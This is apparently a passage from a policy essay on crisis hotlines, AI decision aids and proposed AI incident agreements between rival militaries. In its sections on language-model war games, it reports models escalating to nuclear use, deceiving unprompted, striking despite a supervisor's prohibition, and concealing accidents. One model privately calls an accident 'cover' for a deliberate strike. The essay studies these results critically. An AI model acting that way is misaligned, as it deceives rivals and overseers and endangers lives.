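So far B's behaviour has not depended on A's. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), Schelling asked whether two sides' fears could increase each other. He found that they would not necessarily do so if both sides calculate carefully and each knows how likely the other is to attack without good reason. Either that likelihood is already high enough to make one side strike, or both sides can see that it isn't and have nothing more to fear.

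The result changes when both sides rely on imperfect warning systems. A side that fears attack will accept weaker evidence as a warning, which makes it more likely to attack by mistake. This puts its rival in greater danger, so the rival does the same. Schelling showed that the process settles only if the product of the two sides' reactions is less than 1, where a side's reaction is how much its chance of a mistaken attack rises with the other's. Both would be safer with less sensitive systems, but neither can easily see what evidence the other will accept in an emergency. Thresholds inside an AI decision aid would be just as hard to observe.

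Schelling's conclusion is disputed. Fearon notes that the political scientist Robert Powell found no such spiral between rational adversaries. Schelling's version assumes that each side responds to the other's current behaviour without anticipating how the other will respond. This may not describe a careful government well, but it could fit software that scores B's alert level without accounting for A's own moves as a possible cause.

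In a simpler illustrative model, two sides start at an alert level of 1, and an attack becomes likely at 10. In each cycle, both sides set their level at 1.2 times the other's last one, so after n cycles both are at 1.2 to the power of n. They pass 10 in the thirteenth cycle, which is 65 minutes after the start if each cycle takes five minutes. With a factor of 0.8, a disturbance instead shrinks to less than a tenth of its size in 11 cycles.

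If the two factors differ, their product determines whether the growth continues, as in Schelling's model. When A's factor is 1.2, B can stop the growth on its own by reacting with a factor of 0.8, because 1.2 times 0.8 is 0.96, which is below 1. B could therefore make both sides safer without any agreement, but it would have to be less ready than A.

### When a call can still help

A call is in time only if the two sides can notice what is happening, connect, agree and pass on orders before alert reaches the danger level. Suppose they notice once the alert level has doubled, which takes four cycles and leaves nine before the danger level. If the call and the orders take 30 minutes in total, each cycle has to last more than three minutes and 20 seconds. At five minutes a cycle, the two sides have 15 minutes to spare, but at one minute a cycle they would have only nine minutes for the call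 and the orders. The US-China defence link, which requires 48 hours' notice, would help only if each cycle took more than five hours.

What the callers agree on matters as much as when they talk. If they cut both alert levels in half but keep reacting at 1.2, the levels will be back where they started after four cycles, or 20 minutes. If they agree to react at 0.8, the levels will keep falling after the call. On a short call, A's minister could therefore achieve more by asking B to match only part of A's next move than by arguing about what caused the alarm.

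Slower cycles do not guarantee safety. Schelling's later book *Arms and Influence*, excerpted on the blog Isegoria (2026), describes how railways and army reserves made mobilization in 1914 hard and dangerous to stop once it had begun. Governments had days for diplomacy, but the steps they took to prepare for war were also how they would start one.

### How far real crises fit the models

The strongest reason to doubt the spiral is that people decide whether to follow the software. If each side's software recommends 1.2 times the other's alert level and an officer orders only 80% of that, the factor is again 0.96 and alert levels gradually fall. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* points out that leaders generally want to keep control over escalation, and argues that states confident of surviving a first strike and retaliating have less reason to use AI in dangerous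 ways. In Schelling's terms, such confidence makes a surprise attack less valuable and raises the threshold for striking. But the article also notes that time pressure pushes people toward quick, intuitive judgements. Experiments are needed to show how officers weigh machine advice in practice.

Leaders also discount warnings, as American officers did after dozens of false ones. Discounting makes a spiral less likely but B's task less predictable, because B can't tell how much A trusts its own software.

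Private information and reasons to lie are also present in many crises that end peacefully. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular crisis led to war is like explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. If so, weak reassurance can leave the risk of war higher than it needs to be, but we can't use it to predict which crises will turn violent.

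Talk may also do more than Fearon's model allows. In Trager's *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, a threatened state has options besides backing down or standing firm, such as mobilizing troops or trying to drain its rival's resources. These responses can hurt the state that made the threat, which gives it a reason not to bluff. In Trager's simulations, this kind of diplomacy makes conflict less likely. This is good evidence against dismissing all talk, but it applies more directly to threats than to reassurances, which a rival is less likely to punish.

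Fearon makes an exception for states that deal with each other repeatedly and want a reputation for honesty. This incentive probably helps most with accidents and minor incidents, because a headquarters that lies about a stray drone makes the line less useful in the next incident. A government about to start a major war has less reason to care whether anyone believes its next message.

In laboratory games, people respond to cheap talk more than simple theory predicts. Tingley and Walter found that cheap-talk threats deterred opponents in early rounds, and that players who had made threats became more eager to fight. A threatening call could therefore change the caller's behaviour as well as the listener's. Farrell and Rabin (*Cheap Talk*, 1996) cite a bargaining experiment in which participants did better than the theoretical maximum, and suggest that some people tell the truth even when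 they would gain by lying. But the stakes in such games are small, and a minister in a crisis speaks for a government with far stronger reasons to deceive.

### Agreeing a pause

A call can also be useful when neither side believes the other's explanation, because the two sides can still agree to pause what they are doing. If the pause reduces what either could gain by attacking first, it raises the threshold for striking without changing their estimates. In the worked example, A would attack after B's denial because its estimate of 8.0% is above the 5% threshold. If a pause cuts the value of a surprise attack from 0.95 to 0.85, the threshold rises to 15%, and A can wait even if it still believes B may be lying.

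A serious objection is that an attacker would also want A to pause. Farrell and Rabin discuss a similar problem with two hunters. If both hunt stag, each gets 9, and if both hunt rabbits, each gets 7. If only one hunts stag, he gets nothing and the other gets 8. A hunter who plans to hunt rabbits therefore gains if the other hunts stag, which gives him a reason to promise to hunt stag too, so the promise proves very little. The game theorist Robert Aumann concluded that such promises would not help. Farrell and Rabin find this argument strong but suspect that talking would still lead many hunters to cooperate.

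A military pause shouldn't depend on that suspicion. It is safer for the two sides to take small steps that each can see, so that a side that keeps its promise loses little if the other cheats. Schelling proposed a similar "balanced withdrawal by mutual consent" for a case in which American and Soviet bombers, launched on false warnings, met over the Arctic. It would need a sequence of moves that never gave either side a dangerous advantage, and a way for each to check that the other was complying, such as having aircraft deliberately fly in front of the other side's radar. He argued that the two sides should work out both beforehand, since they might have only hours to negotiate, or no time at all.

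Having a plan in advance also avoids a problem with improvised talks, in which each side would like the other to withdraw first or further. Farrell and Rabin compare the result to two people on a pavement who keep stepping into each other's way. The callers can accept a default plan, such as both ships turning away at the same minute, without bargaining.

In the invented encounter, the two destroyers could turn away from each other at full speed. Doubling the 40 kilometres between them would take a little over 20 minutes and would double the warning each had of a missile. The drone would reach A's ship well before then, so the pause would need a separate rule for it. B could agree to let A shoot the drone down and not to treat this as an attack. An innocent B would lose a drone that it can't control anyway, while an attacker would give up its weapon. A could agree to this rule without accepting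 that the control link had failed, and B could do so without accepting that A's software had good reason to call the drone an attack.

A pause can also fail if one side uses it to bring up more forces, or if it lasts too long. Schelling warned that crews tire and aircraft run out of fuel, so a force on high alert may eventually have to attack or stand down. The two sides therefore need to agree on what happens when the pause ends. Their officers also need instructions in case the software does not recognize an agreed move. If A's system has learned that warships turn before firing, its threat score for B's ship will rise when the ship turns away as promised. A's captain will then need orders to keep to the pause unless something other than the turn points to an attack.

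## Experiments on people and models in simulated crises

In theory, a message that an attacker would be unlikely to send should lower an officer's estimate of the danger, even when a screen shows a threat. Experiments can test whether people respond that way. Some researchers have asked volunteers to identify a target, given them a machine's advice, and recorded whether they changed their minds. Others have had people or language models play governments in a simulated crisis.

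### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to defer to a machine's advice. In the opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, people reject the advice even when they have evidence that the machine is more reliable than they are. During a crisis call, an officer with automation bias may dismiss a rival's true explanation because the software still shows a threat, while an officer with algorithm aversion may believe a false explanation even though the software correctly shows a threat.

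Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to identify whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person did ten more with a time limit of 7 or 10 seconds and some of the aircraft's features hidden. In most rounds, after participants answered, a supposed team member recommended an answer, which was right or wrong at random. The survey described this adviser as either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. Participants could then keep their answer or switch.

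Participants switched answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an algorithm, the chance of switching depended on how much people knew about AI and had used it. Horowitz and Kahn estimate that it was 20% for those with the least background, rose to a peak of 25% as background increased, then fell to 16% for those with the most. They compare this curve to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their understanding of it. People who got every practice round right switched after an algorithm's advice 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right.

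These differences are modest, and switching was not always a mistake, because about half the advice was correct. Still, the curve suggests that officers with some experience of AI could be easier to mislead than either novices or experts. Many of Maven's newer users may have that level of experience.

### Cadets compared with civilians

Trained officers may behave differently from the public. In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, participants could check the aircraft against a guide. The cadets followed an algorithm's wrong advice in 3.9% of the easier rounds with an algorithm, and the civilians did so in 9.0%. Those totals include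 rounds where the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians, based on a statistical model that adjusts for age, sex, skill and AI background.

The cadets were also better at the task. During practice, they identified 77% of the aircraft correctly, while the civilians identified 52%, hardly better than guessing between two options. If first answers in the easier rounds were as accurate as in practice, the cadets abandoned about one in ten correct answers after wrong advice, and the civilians about one in three. Many of the civilians' correct answers were probably guesses, which people give up easily. But the gap between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training explains it, though they say they cannot prove this. The civilians also took the survey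 in 2022, when AI tools were much less familiar than in 2025.

Algorithm aversion looks far more common than automation bias in this study. The cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of rounds and the civilians in 45.1%. These figures probably overstate distrust, because the analysis seems to include rounds in which the algorithm agreed with the participant. The researchers describe it as covering rounds in which the algorithm contradicted the participant, but the cadets had about 520 easier rounds with an algorithm and the analysis includes 516. A cadet who answered correctly and kept that answer after the algorithm agreed would then be counted as rejecting correct advice. Kahn and colleagues also acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the algorithm from participants' confidence in their own first answers.

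The cadets switched nearly twice as often after advice from an extensively tested adviser as after advice from one still in testing. Whether the adviser was a person or an algorithm made almost no difference.

### When a rival contradicts the screen

In both surveys people answered before hearing the advice, and they usually kept their first answer. In the invented encounter between ships A and B, the software's advice comes first. A's software labels the drone an attack, and A's captain may adopt that label as his or her own judgement before B calls. B is then asking the captain to change his or her mind. Since the cadets treated people and algorithms almost alike, the order of the advice may matter more than its source. If so, the captain would be more open to B's explanation before settling on an answer than afterwards. A's crew could write down its own reading of the radar track before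 looking at the score, or treat an alert as provisional until B has had a chance to reply.

The captain also has a reason to discount B that no participant had, because B may be lying, whereas every adviser in the surveys was supposedly on the participant's own team. The cadets' interest in test records is mildly encouraging. It suggests that officers might also give more weight to a rival whose earlier messages had proved accurate, though the surveys didn't test this. American and Russian officers, for example, could judge each other's accuracy from thousands of missile notices.

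Researchers could fairly easily test whether a message from an aircraft's owner leads people to reject an algorithm's wrong label. They could show participants an aircraft and the label, then give half of them a message from the owner that contradicts it. If 80% of people would keep a wrong label without a message, about 1,100 people in each group would be enough to detect a fall to 75%. Researchers could also vary how often the owner's past messages had been true. They should compare the results with a group that saw the same aircraft without an algorithm, because people may distrust a rival just as much when they misidentified the aircraft themselves.

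### War games with human players

War games put people under more realistic pressure than surveys do, because players argue in teams and face the results of their earlier moves. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (RAND, 2020) describes a game set in a future East Asian conflict where both sides had many autonomous weapons. Some players switched their systems to more autonomous settings to show resolve, and the speed of these systems then led to unintended escalation. A single game can show that such escalation is possible, but not how likely it is.

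The players' choice would also make a hotline less useful. A force that can fire without waiting for a person looks more committed, but it gives the other side less time to call and explain an accident. Experimental work by Schwartz and Horowitz, cited in Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), gives the players' reasoning some support. It suggests that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because humans have less control over them. A government that wants to look tough could therefore use a crisis call to announce that its forces will respond automatically, rather than to reassure the other side.

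Other games with human players have varied one feature of a crisis at a time. Erik Lin-Greenberg ran games in which an adversary shot down either a drone or a crewed aircraft, and found that teams responded less forcefully to the loss of a drone. This supports the idea that uncrewed craft can make an incident easier to contain. However, the drones in those games were doing what their operators wanted, and a drone that has lost its link and is heading for a ship raises a different problem. Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues varied whether nuclear command networks were vulnerable to cyberattack, but those networks link a government to its own forces rather than to a rival.

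None of these games varied whether the two sides could talk to each other. Laboratory games such as Tingley and Walter's have varied messages between opponents, but their players got no machine advice and played for small sums. Neither kind of study can therefore show whether a hotline works less well once each side relies on AI.

A game could test whether a hotline reduces escalation less when teams use AI. Half the teams would have a working hotline and half would not. Within each group, half would receive an AI assessment and half a human analyst's report with the same content and error rate. A smaller reduction in escalation from the hotline among the teams with AI would be direct evidence of the effect. The experiment would be difficult because it needs many teams. With five people on each side, running ten games in each of the four conditions would take 400 people and would still reveal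 only a large effect.

### Early games between language models

Language models cost much less to use than human participants, so researchers have used them as stand-ins for governments. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) ran games in which one model played all eight invented countries over 14 simulated days. Each day, every country could send public or private messages and choose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to a nuclear strike. Another model summarised the consequences. The researchers tested five models in three opening scenarios, with ten games for each combination.

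Each action had a score, from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear attack. All five models escalated at first, and none showed a statistically significant de-escalation over the two weeks. In the scenario that began without a conflict, GPT-3.5's average score rose from about 10 to 26. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons. GPT-3.5 used them about once per game in that scenario, and a version of GPT-4 without safety training used them about 20 times, or once for every three messages it sent.

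The game included much communication but was not designed to measure its effect. Rivera and colleagues treated sending a message as a neutral action, so a reassurance and an ultimatum counted the same. Their main result resembles an older finding they cite, by John Emery, that war games that relied heavily on computers were more likely to end in nuclear use. One proposed explanation is that the computers did not account for burdens that human players feel, such as moral responsibility.

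*Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth and colleagues, directly compared language models with people. In its game, 214 national security experts responded to a crisis between the United States and China, and language models simulated teams of players in the same situation. The models and experts agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions and differed systematically on the rest, in ways that depended on the model used. Payne describes the models as significantly more aggressive than the experts and easily swayed by how the scenario was framed.

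The weakness most relevant to crisis communication was that the model-generated players did not really interact with each other in the simulated discussions. Giving them different backgrounds or preferences did not make them behave like different people. Someone on a crisis call has to respond to what the other person has just said and recognise that the other person sees the situation differently. Lamparth and colleagues advised against using language models for such decisions at all.

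Some later models had the same problems. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Xu and colleagues tested 12 newer models in 2025, including o1 and Claude 3.5, and found catastrophic actions and deception without any instruction to deceive. Better reasoning did not prevent this, and some simulations included a nuclear strike that the model's supervisor had forbidden. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) adapts Rivera and colleagues' design to study the legal and moral risks of models' military decisions.

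### Whether better instructions are enough

The main reply to these warnings is that researchers used the models carelessly. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated part of the experiment by Rivera and colleagues with a small model that had little safety training, which they expected to be hard to restrain. They changed the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, and added fewer than 50 words to the prompt, both of which any user can do.

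| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1.0) | 6.37 | – |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Prompt to weigh goals against unintended reactions | 4.61 | 28% |
| Prompt to consider de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

With the de-escalation prompt, the model stopped using nuclear weapons. A summary of research on escalation had much less effect, cutting the average score by 8%. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature, especially since governments will use them anyway.

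This is good evidence that escalation in these games is not a fixed property of language models, but weaker evidence that the models are safe to use, because the scores still rose over the 14 days under every setting. Elbaum and Panter also acknowledge that the game can't measure how well the countries achieved aims other than avoiding escalation. A model that always recommended restraint would score very well but be a poor adviser to a country about to be attacked.

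If 50 words can cut escalation by more than half, other wording might raise it just as easily. Two headquarters could buy the same model and receive different advice about the same event because their staffs had written different instructions. Neither would normally know the other's instructions, and a minister on a hotline may not know what their own staff wrote. Elbaum and Panter also cite a study by Jensen and colleagues in which models acted most aggressively when playing the United States or Britain, so the country named in the prompt can also affect the result.

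### What newer models did with messages

Payne's simulation is more useful on communication because it recorded each player's announcements separately from its actions. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's next move, and then chose a public signal and an action. The signal did not have to be true. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne placed these options on a scale from −95 to 1,000 that the models could not see.

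| Model | Action matched signal | Action went further | Action fell short | Rivals rated its signals highly credible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 75% | 10% | 15% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72% | 18% | 11% | 51% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 24% | 26% | 21% |

Claude signaled less honestly as the stakes rose, which the averages do not show. At low levels of escalation, its actions matched its signals 84% of the time. Once it moved into the middle range, which includes nuclear threats and limited nuclear use, it went further than it had announced 70% of the time. Its rivals could see this record but did not adapt to it. This pattern would be especially dangerous for a government on the other end of a hotline, because years of accurate messages about minor incidents would be little evidence that the next message in a serious crisis was accurate. Fearon's argument about reputation suggests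 the same danger with human leaders.

The matching rates may overstate how closely all three models' actions followed their signals. Payne counts an action as a match if it comes within 50 points of the signal, and almost all the conventional options lie between 0 and 100. A model could announce comprehensive sanctions (30 points), launch a ground advance with sustained bombardment (70 points) and still count as honest.

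Payne counted 285 threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that", and the rival backed down on the next turn after only 27% of them. Trust did not always prevent escalation either. When Claude played itself, each side found the other highly credible, but they reached nuclear use on turn 4. GPT-5.2 also trusted its own copy, and that game lasted the full 40 turns without a nuclear strike. There was only one game of each kind, so the contrast may not hold up, but it makes sense because a believable signal calms a crisis only if it is a signal of restraint.

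GPT-5.2 escalated much further in games with deadlines. Its highest action in each game had a median score of 175 points without a deadline, which corresponds to moving nuclear weapons forward, and 900 with one, which falls between the two highest levels of nuclear threat. The games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so time pressure may not explain the whole difference. Still, a headquarters that tested a model only in exercises without deadlines might get quite different advice in a crisis where it had only minutes to decide.

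One game shows that a message can do little if it arrives late. GPT-5.2 was losing to Gemini as a deadline approached, and had often threatened more than it carried out. On the second-to-last turn, it announced a nuclear threat but launched only a conventional attack. On the last turn, it announced a campaign of nuclear strikes and chose that action, which a simulated accident then escalated to all-out war. Gemini had predicted a conventional attack, citing its rival's record of empty threats. Payne describes GPT-5.2 as exploiting that reputation, although its final signal was true. Gemini could see each signal only on the following turn, alongside the action, so the game ended before it could see the last one.

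This rule limits what the simulation can show about hotlines. A signal worked more like a public statement released during an attack than a call beforehand. No player could ask a question, hear the answer and then decide what to do. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) comes closer to testing a channel, because it compares a baseline game with one in which the models can communicate. It also describes how the models use public messages to signal intentions and make up informal rules. But all its players are models, so any effect of communication may not carry over to people.

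### Accidents that no player explained

Payne also built in accidents, which make the simulation especially relevant to incident notifications. Whenever a model chose a nuclear-level action, the simulation had a 5 to 15% chance of replacing it with an action one to three steps higher. Only the side that had the accident knew it was unintended. Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games, on 46 turns in total.

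The models could have told their rivals that an action was accidental, and were prompted to consider doing so, but none ever did. Claude reasoned privately that an accident "may actually provide cover" for a nuclear move it was making on purpose. Gemini decided that its rival probably now thought it more reckless than it was, and planned to use that impression to hold on to territory. The models also tended to read their rivals' accidents as deliberate. After one of Claude's accidents, GPT-5.2 concluded that Claude had a consistent bias toward escalation.

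The rules of the game probably explain some of this silence. They gave territory to whichever side escalated further, and enough territory won the game. Several scenarios also included a warning that backing down would bring disaster. A player who admitted to an accident would have looked less willing to escalate and gained little in return. The same rules may help explain why no model chose any of the eight options for making a concession. Johnson, by contrast, sent his 1967 message about the Liberty to keep out of a war, and he was not playing under rules that rewarded escalation.

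Payne answers the charge that the set-up decided the outcome by noting that the three models behaved very differently when given the same descriptions of the two countries, and that each kept its style whichever side it played. This is a fair reply for the differences between models, but not for their silence about accidents. All three models were silent, so a shared cause such as the scoring could easily be responsible. Running the same games with a reward for avoiding nuclear war would help settle the matter.

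No model disclosed an accident, so the simulation also can't show whether a rival would have believed such a disclosure. That would probably have depended on timing. The damage was already visible when the next turn began, and by then a deliberate attacker would have had the same reason to claim an accident.

### What carries over to a real headquarters

The survey results probably show the direction of the effects in real crises but not their size, because participants faced no danger and bore no responsibility for a wrong answer. Horowitz and Kahn justified surveying the public by arguing that low-ranking personnel usually identify aircraft, and that there was no reason to expect ordinary adults to do it differently. Their later study with Samotin weakens that defence, since cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as civilians of the same age. Experienced officers may differ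 from cadets just as much, in either direction. Kahn and colleagues also note that an organisation can cause the same problem if it instructs officers, through its procedures, to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants. Even a well-trained officer would then have to follow the system's advice.

The model games are harder to apply to decision aids. A model playing a president picks goals, judges the rival and orders attacks, and no one above it can refuse its choices, whereas a decision aid only advises an officer. Payne accepts this and writes that no one proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. He defends the games as a way to explore many crises cheaply if researchers calibrate them against human behavior. Calibrating them for hotlines would require human games with and without one. Payne also says that 21 games are too few for statistical confidence in every finding,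 and that newer versions would soon replace the models he tested. Rivera and colleagues call their study a proof of concept.

The games are more informative about language models that brief leaders or draft messages, because those models do some of the same work as Payne's players. If a staff officer asks for options after B's drone loses its link, the model may leave out the option of telling A. A headquarters could check this by writing a hundred versions of the incident, asking the software it uses for advice on each, and counting how often the model suggests promptly notifying the other side. It should repeat the test with a deadline in the prompt and with different instructions, since both changed the results in simulations. If the model often omits this suggestion, a standing order to send the notification would be safer than waiting for the software to recommend it.

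## Proposals for AI-specific agreements

An order to notify a rival is useful only if the two sides have agreed who receives the message, what it contains and what happens next. Existing arrangements settle little of this for AI. INCSEA leaves out uncrewed aircraft, and the US-China defence link requires 48 hours' notice. Since 2021 researchers have proposed agreements to fill these gaps, some of which would govern how uncrewed craft behave, while others would give governments a way to report that an AI system has failed.

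### An incidents agreement for autonomous craft

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an International Autonomous Incidents Agreement in CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021). They modelled it on INCSEA and intended it mainly for air and sea encounters. States would agree on how their autonomous craft behave near other forces and would share information about sending them into disputed areas. Officers would consult each other directly about incidents, possibly over a hotline.

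The proposal addresses two failures. First, a craft may follow its programming when its commander would have wanted something else, and the other side then can't tell whether anyone intended what it did. Horowitz and Scharre argued that a human officer can follow an order such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war", while the software of 2021 could not. Language models can now interpret such an order, but a rival still can't see how they have interpreted it. Second, a craft that is out of contact can't be recalled after a ceasefire. Similarly, British and American troops fought the Battle of New Orleans in 1815 because news of the peace treaty had not reached them.

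Horowitz and Scharre suggest rules about outward behaviour, because the crew of a passing ship can observe how a drone behaves but cannot inspect its code. Crews could likewise observe whether other ships followed the Incidents at Sea Agreement (INCSEA). Horowitz and Scharre also prefer rules that a state would harm itself by breaking. For example, an army that fakes surrenders gives its enemy reason to stop accepting real ones.

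One proposal is for states to declare that their autonomous craft will never fire first but will fire back. If every state did so, none would gain by starting a fight. But this relies on each craft recognising incoming fire correctly. If one state's vessel mistakes a flare for a missile and shoots at another state's vessel, the second vessel really has come under fire, and the rule requires it to shoot back. The two would then be fighting because of one false positive, although each had followed the rule based on what it detected.

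Requiring a person to approve any use of weapons in peacetime encounters would reduce this danger. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon policy chief, suggests a pledge to require this in his reply to Sisson in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, a Brookings Institution discussion between American and Chinese experts. An uncrewed boat might be lost while waiting for approval, but a navy can usually accept that loss in peacetime.

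Horowitz and Scharre also consider using paint, lights or radio broadcasts to show how autonomous a craft is. A navy could mislabel its craft deliberately, or by mistake, since operators have sometimes misunderstood how their own automated systems worked. A misleading mark could be worse than no mark if the other side trusted it.

Rules also fail when states gain too much by breaking them. In the First World War, submarines could not follow the old rules for attacking merchant ships without surfacing and exposing themselves, and unrestricted submarine warfare followed. States may face similar pressure when using autonomous craft in wartime, so an autonomous incidents agreement is more promising for peacetime encounters. There was some early Chinese interest. In 2020, Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the PLA, called for US-China measures that would include military AI, and gave INCSEA as an example.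 Yet *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, written after November 2024, still lists such an agreement only as something states could try.

### Shugart's rules for uncrewed craft

Thomas Shugart's 2024 study for CNAS sets out how the United States could reach an agreement with China on uncrewed ships and aircraft in stages. It would first declare rules for its own uncrewed craft while allies and partners such as Japan, Australia and the Philippines adopted matching ones. It would then negotiate minimal changes through its existing maritime talks with China, and later a fuller agreement. Under that agreement, crewed ships and aircraft would have radio frequencies for contacting uncrewed ones where feasible, and neither side would blind the sensors that uncrewed craft use to avoid collisions.

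The study also recommends defining possible exclusion zones for armed uncrewed craft and a signal to show that a craft is out of control. The zones would prevent some encounters in which a crew has to guess whether a drone will fire. If an encounter still happens, the signal would give the crew another explanation for the drone's strange behaviour.

Shugart sorts possible rules by whether the other side could check them. A crew can observe a craft's position, speed, lights and markings, compare its broadcasts with radar, and sometimes see its weapons. The crew can't easily tell whether a person or a program is steering, when the craft will use force, or how many small craft are in the area. An exclusion zone would therefore be easier to enforce against a large drone with missiles under its wings than against a swarm of small ones with explosives inside.

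His proposed ban on nuclear weapons aboard uncrewed craft fails this test, since he lists nuclear cargo among the things that are hard to verify. Horowitz and Scharre had proposed a similar ban covering uncrewed bombers, fighters and submarines, but not missiles. They reasoned that a crew provides a second layer of control if software fails or someone hacks the link. They knew of no state that had deployed such a craft, so most governments would give up little by agreeing. Russia would have given up more, because it was reportedly developing a nuclear-armed underwater drone.

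Either side could exempt its craft at any time from any of Shugart's rules except the nuclear ban. This makes the agreement easier to sign but less dependable in a crisis, and Shugart accepts that governments might set it aside then. If one side announced an exemption during a dispute, the other might reasonably take it as preparation for an attack. A waiting period before exemptions took effect would give the two sides time to talk, though a government that expected to need its drones soon would resist one.

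### The 2023 workshop list

OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab held a workshop on confidence-building measures for foundation models, the large general-purpose models that include language models. These models are closer to the software used to brief ministers than to the software that steers drones. The workshop's proceedings (Shoker, Reddie et al., 2023) list measures including crisis hotlines, incident sharing, system cards, table-top exercises and joint red teaming, in which testers try to make a model fail.

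The participants wanted hotlines for establishing who or what had caused an escalation. Sharing information about incidents would let other users look for the same fault before it caused a crisis. After an accident, a rival could compare the model's behaviour with its system card, which describes what the model is for, where it performs badly and how it did in tests. Officers could practise this comparison in joint exercises before they had to make it under pressure.

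A military seems unlikely to publish a full card. The US Air Force's missile-recognition program failed on images from an unfamiliar angle, and an enemy could have learned from an honest card which angle to choose. Shoker and colleagues add that outsiders often can't confirm what a card contains, and that adversaries may exaggerate or understate what their models can do. Horowitz and Scharre warn that sharing good testing methods may also help a rival build more effective weapons. They leave open whether a reliable enemy system is more dangerous than an accident-prone one.

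A narrower card could avoid some of this. B could publish only what its drones do when they lose contact, without revealing how well their cameras recognise targets.

The workshop also discussed fake messages. In March 2022 a fabricated video showed Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, telling soldiers to surrender, and the participants expected future fakes to be able to hold a conversation. For crisis channels, Kahl recommends that both governments agree on ways to verify text and voice, and that they promise not to use AI to simulate or manipulate official communications.

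### Multilateral options and CATALINK

Writing for UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, Puscas examines voluntary measures that many states could adopt together, such as exchanging information about national policies. A wide agreement suits signals and rules of conduct because a ship may meet a drone from any country. But broad negotiations are slow, and UN talks on conventional weapons leave out many uses of AI. Shoker and colleagues point out that a language model isn't obviously a weapon, although it can influence a conflict. According to Shugart's study, China favours multilateral over bilateral verification and tends to see trust as a precondition for verification, while Western governments hope verification will create trust.

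The Institute for Security and Technology has designed CATALINK, a system that would let leaders send short encrypted messages in a crisis from simple, durable devices. A network of radio relays would carry the messages even if telephone lines and the internet failed. Anyone could inspect the hardware and software, so no government would have to trust a rival's equipment. Several governments could also share the network. The nine nuclear-armed states would need one terminal in each capital, instead of 36 separate lines to connect every pair.

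A shared network would help with damaged cables, forged messages and crises that involve three countries, like the loss of the Russian Il-20 over Syria, though it couldn't make anyone answer. Shoker and colleagues mention that one major power may try to exploit crisis communication between two others. The network would therefore need private messages as well as messages to everyone.

### The IAPS channel for AI incidents

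The most detailed design for a US-China channel is in Karson and Koh's paper for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. They argue that existing channels are too slow for AI incidents, lack technical experts and agreed procedures, and are too exposed to politics. Officials would use the new channel to share facts about an incident, but not accusations or intelligence. Both governments would formally recognize the channel, but participation would be voluntary and create no enforceable duties. Regular non-emergency exchanges would keep it in use, as missile notifications do for the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers.

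A three-tier framework would govern when officials use the channel and how it operates in each case. It draws on distinctions made by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies. NIST's slide deck *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes information sharing as a continuous exchange for learning and prevention, and incident reporting as a formal notification to a government body. Karson and Koh prefer "notification" to "reporting" because it sounds less like a legal duty.

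The proposal covers risks that both Washington and Beijing have reason to fear, such as malfunctions, loss of control, and criminals stealing a powerful model. Other mechanisms would handle clearly hostile acts by a state. The two governments might still disagree about what is dangerous. Lonergan notes that China sees AI's risks partly as threats to its regime and ruling party, so an incident that Beijing considers urgent might look to Washington like political speech.

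Karson and Koh's definition of an incident leaves a larger gap for military use. It covers events that endanger life or property and require "an urgent large-scale response". A single stray drone or a wrong threat score on a warship wouldn't meet that definition, though either could start a fight.

*Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, a later IAPS paper by Godek and Elmgren, partly fills the gap. It proposes a standing dialogue with military and non-military subgroups, modelled on the two countries' maritime consultations. The two governments would use it to agree definitions, share information routinely, set notification procedures and review incidents afterwards. For military AI in the physical world, they would adapt their existing defence channels. This would give them a way to handle military incidents, but it would rely on channels that China has left unanswered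 before.

### The Brookings-Tsinghua recommendations

Experts from the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have discussed AI and national security since 2019. In September 2026, two participants, Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, published recommendations in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. Baptista and Chen (2026) describe the recommendations in the Reuters article *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*.

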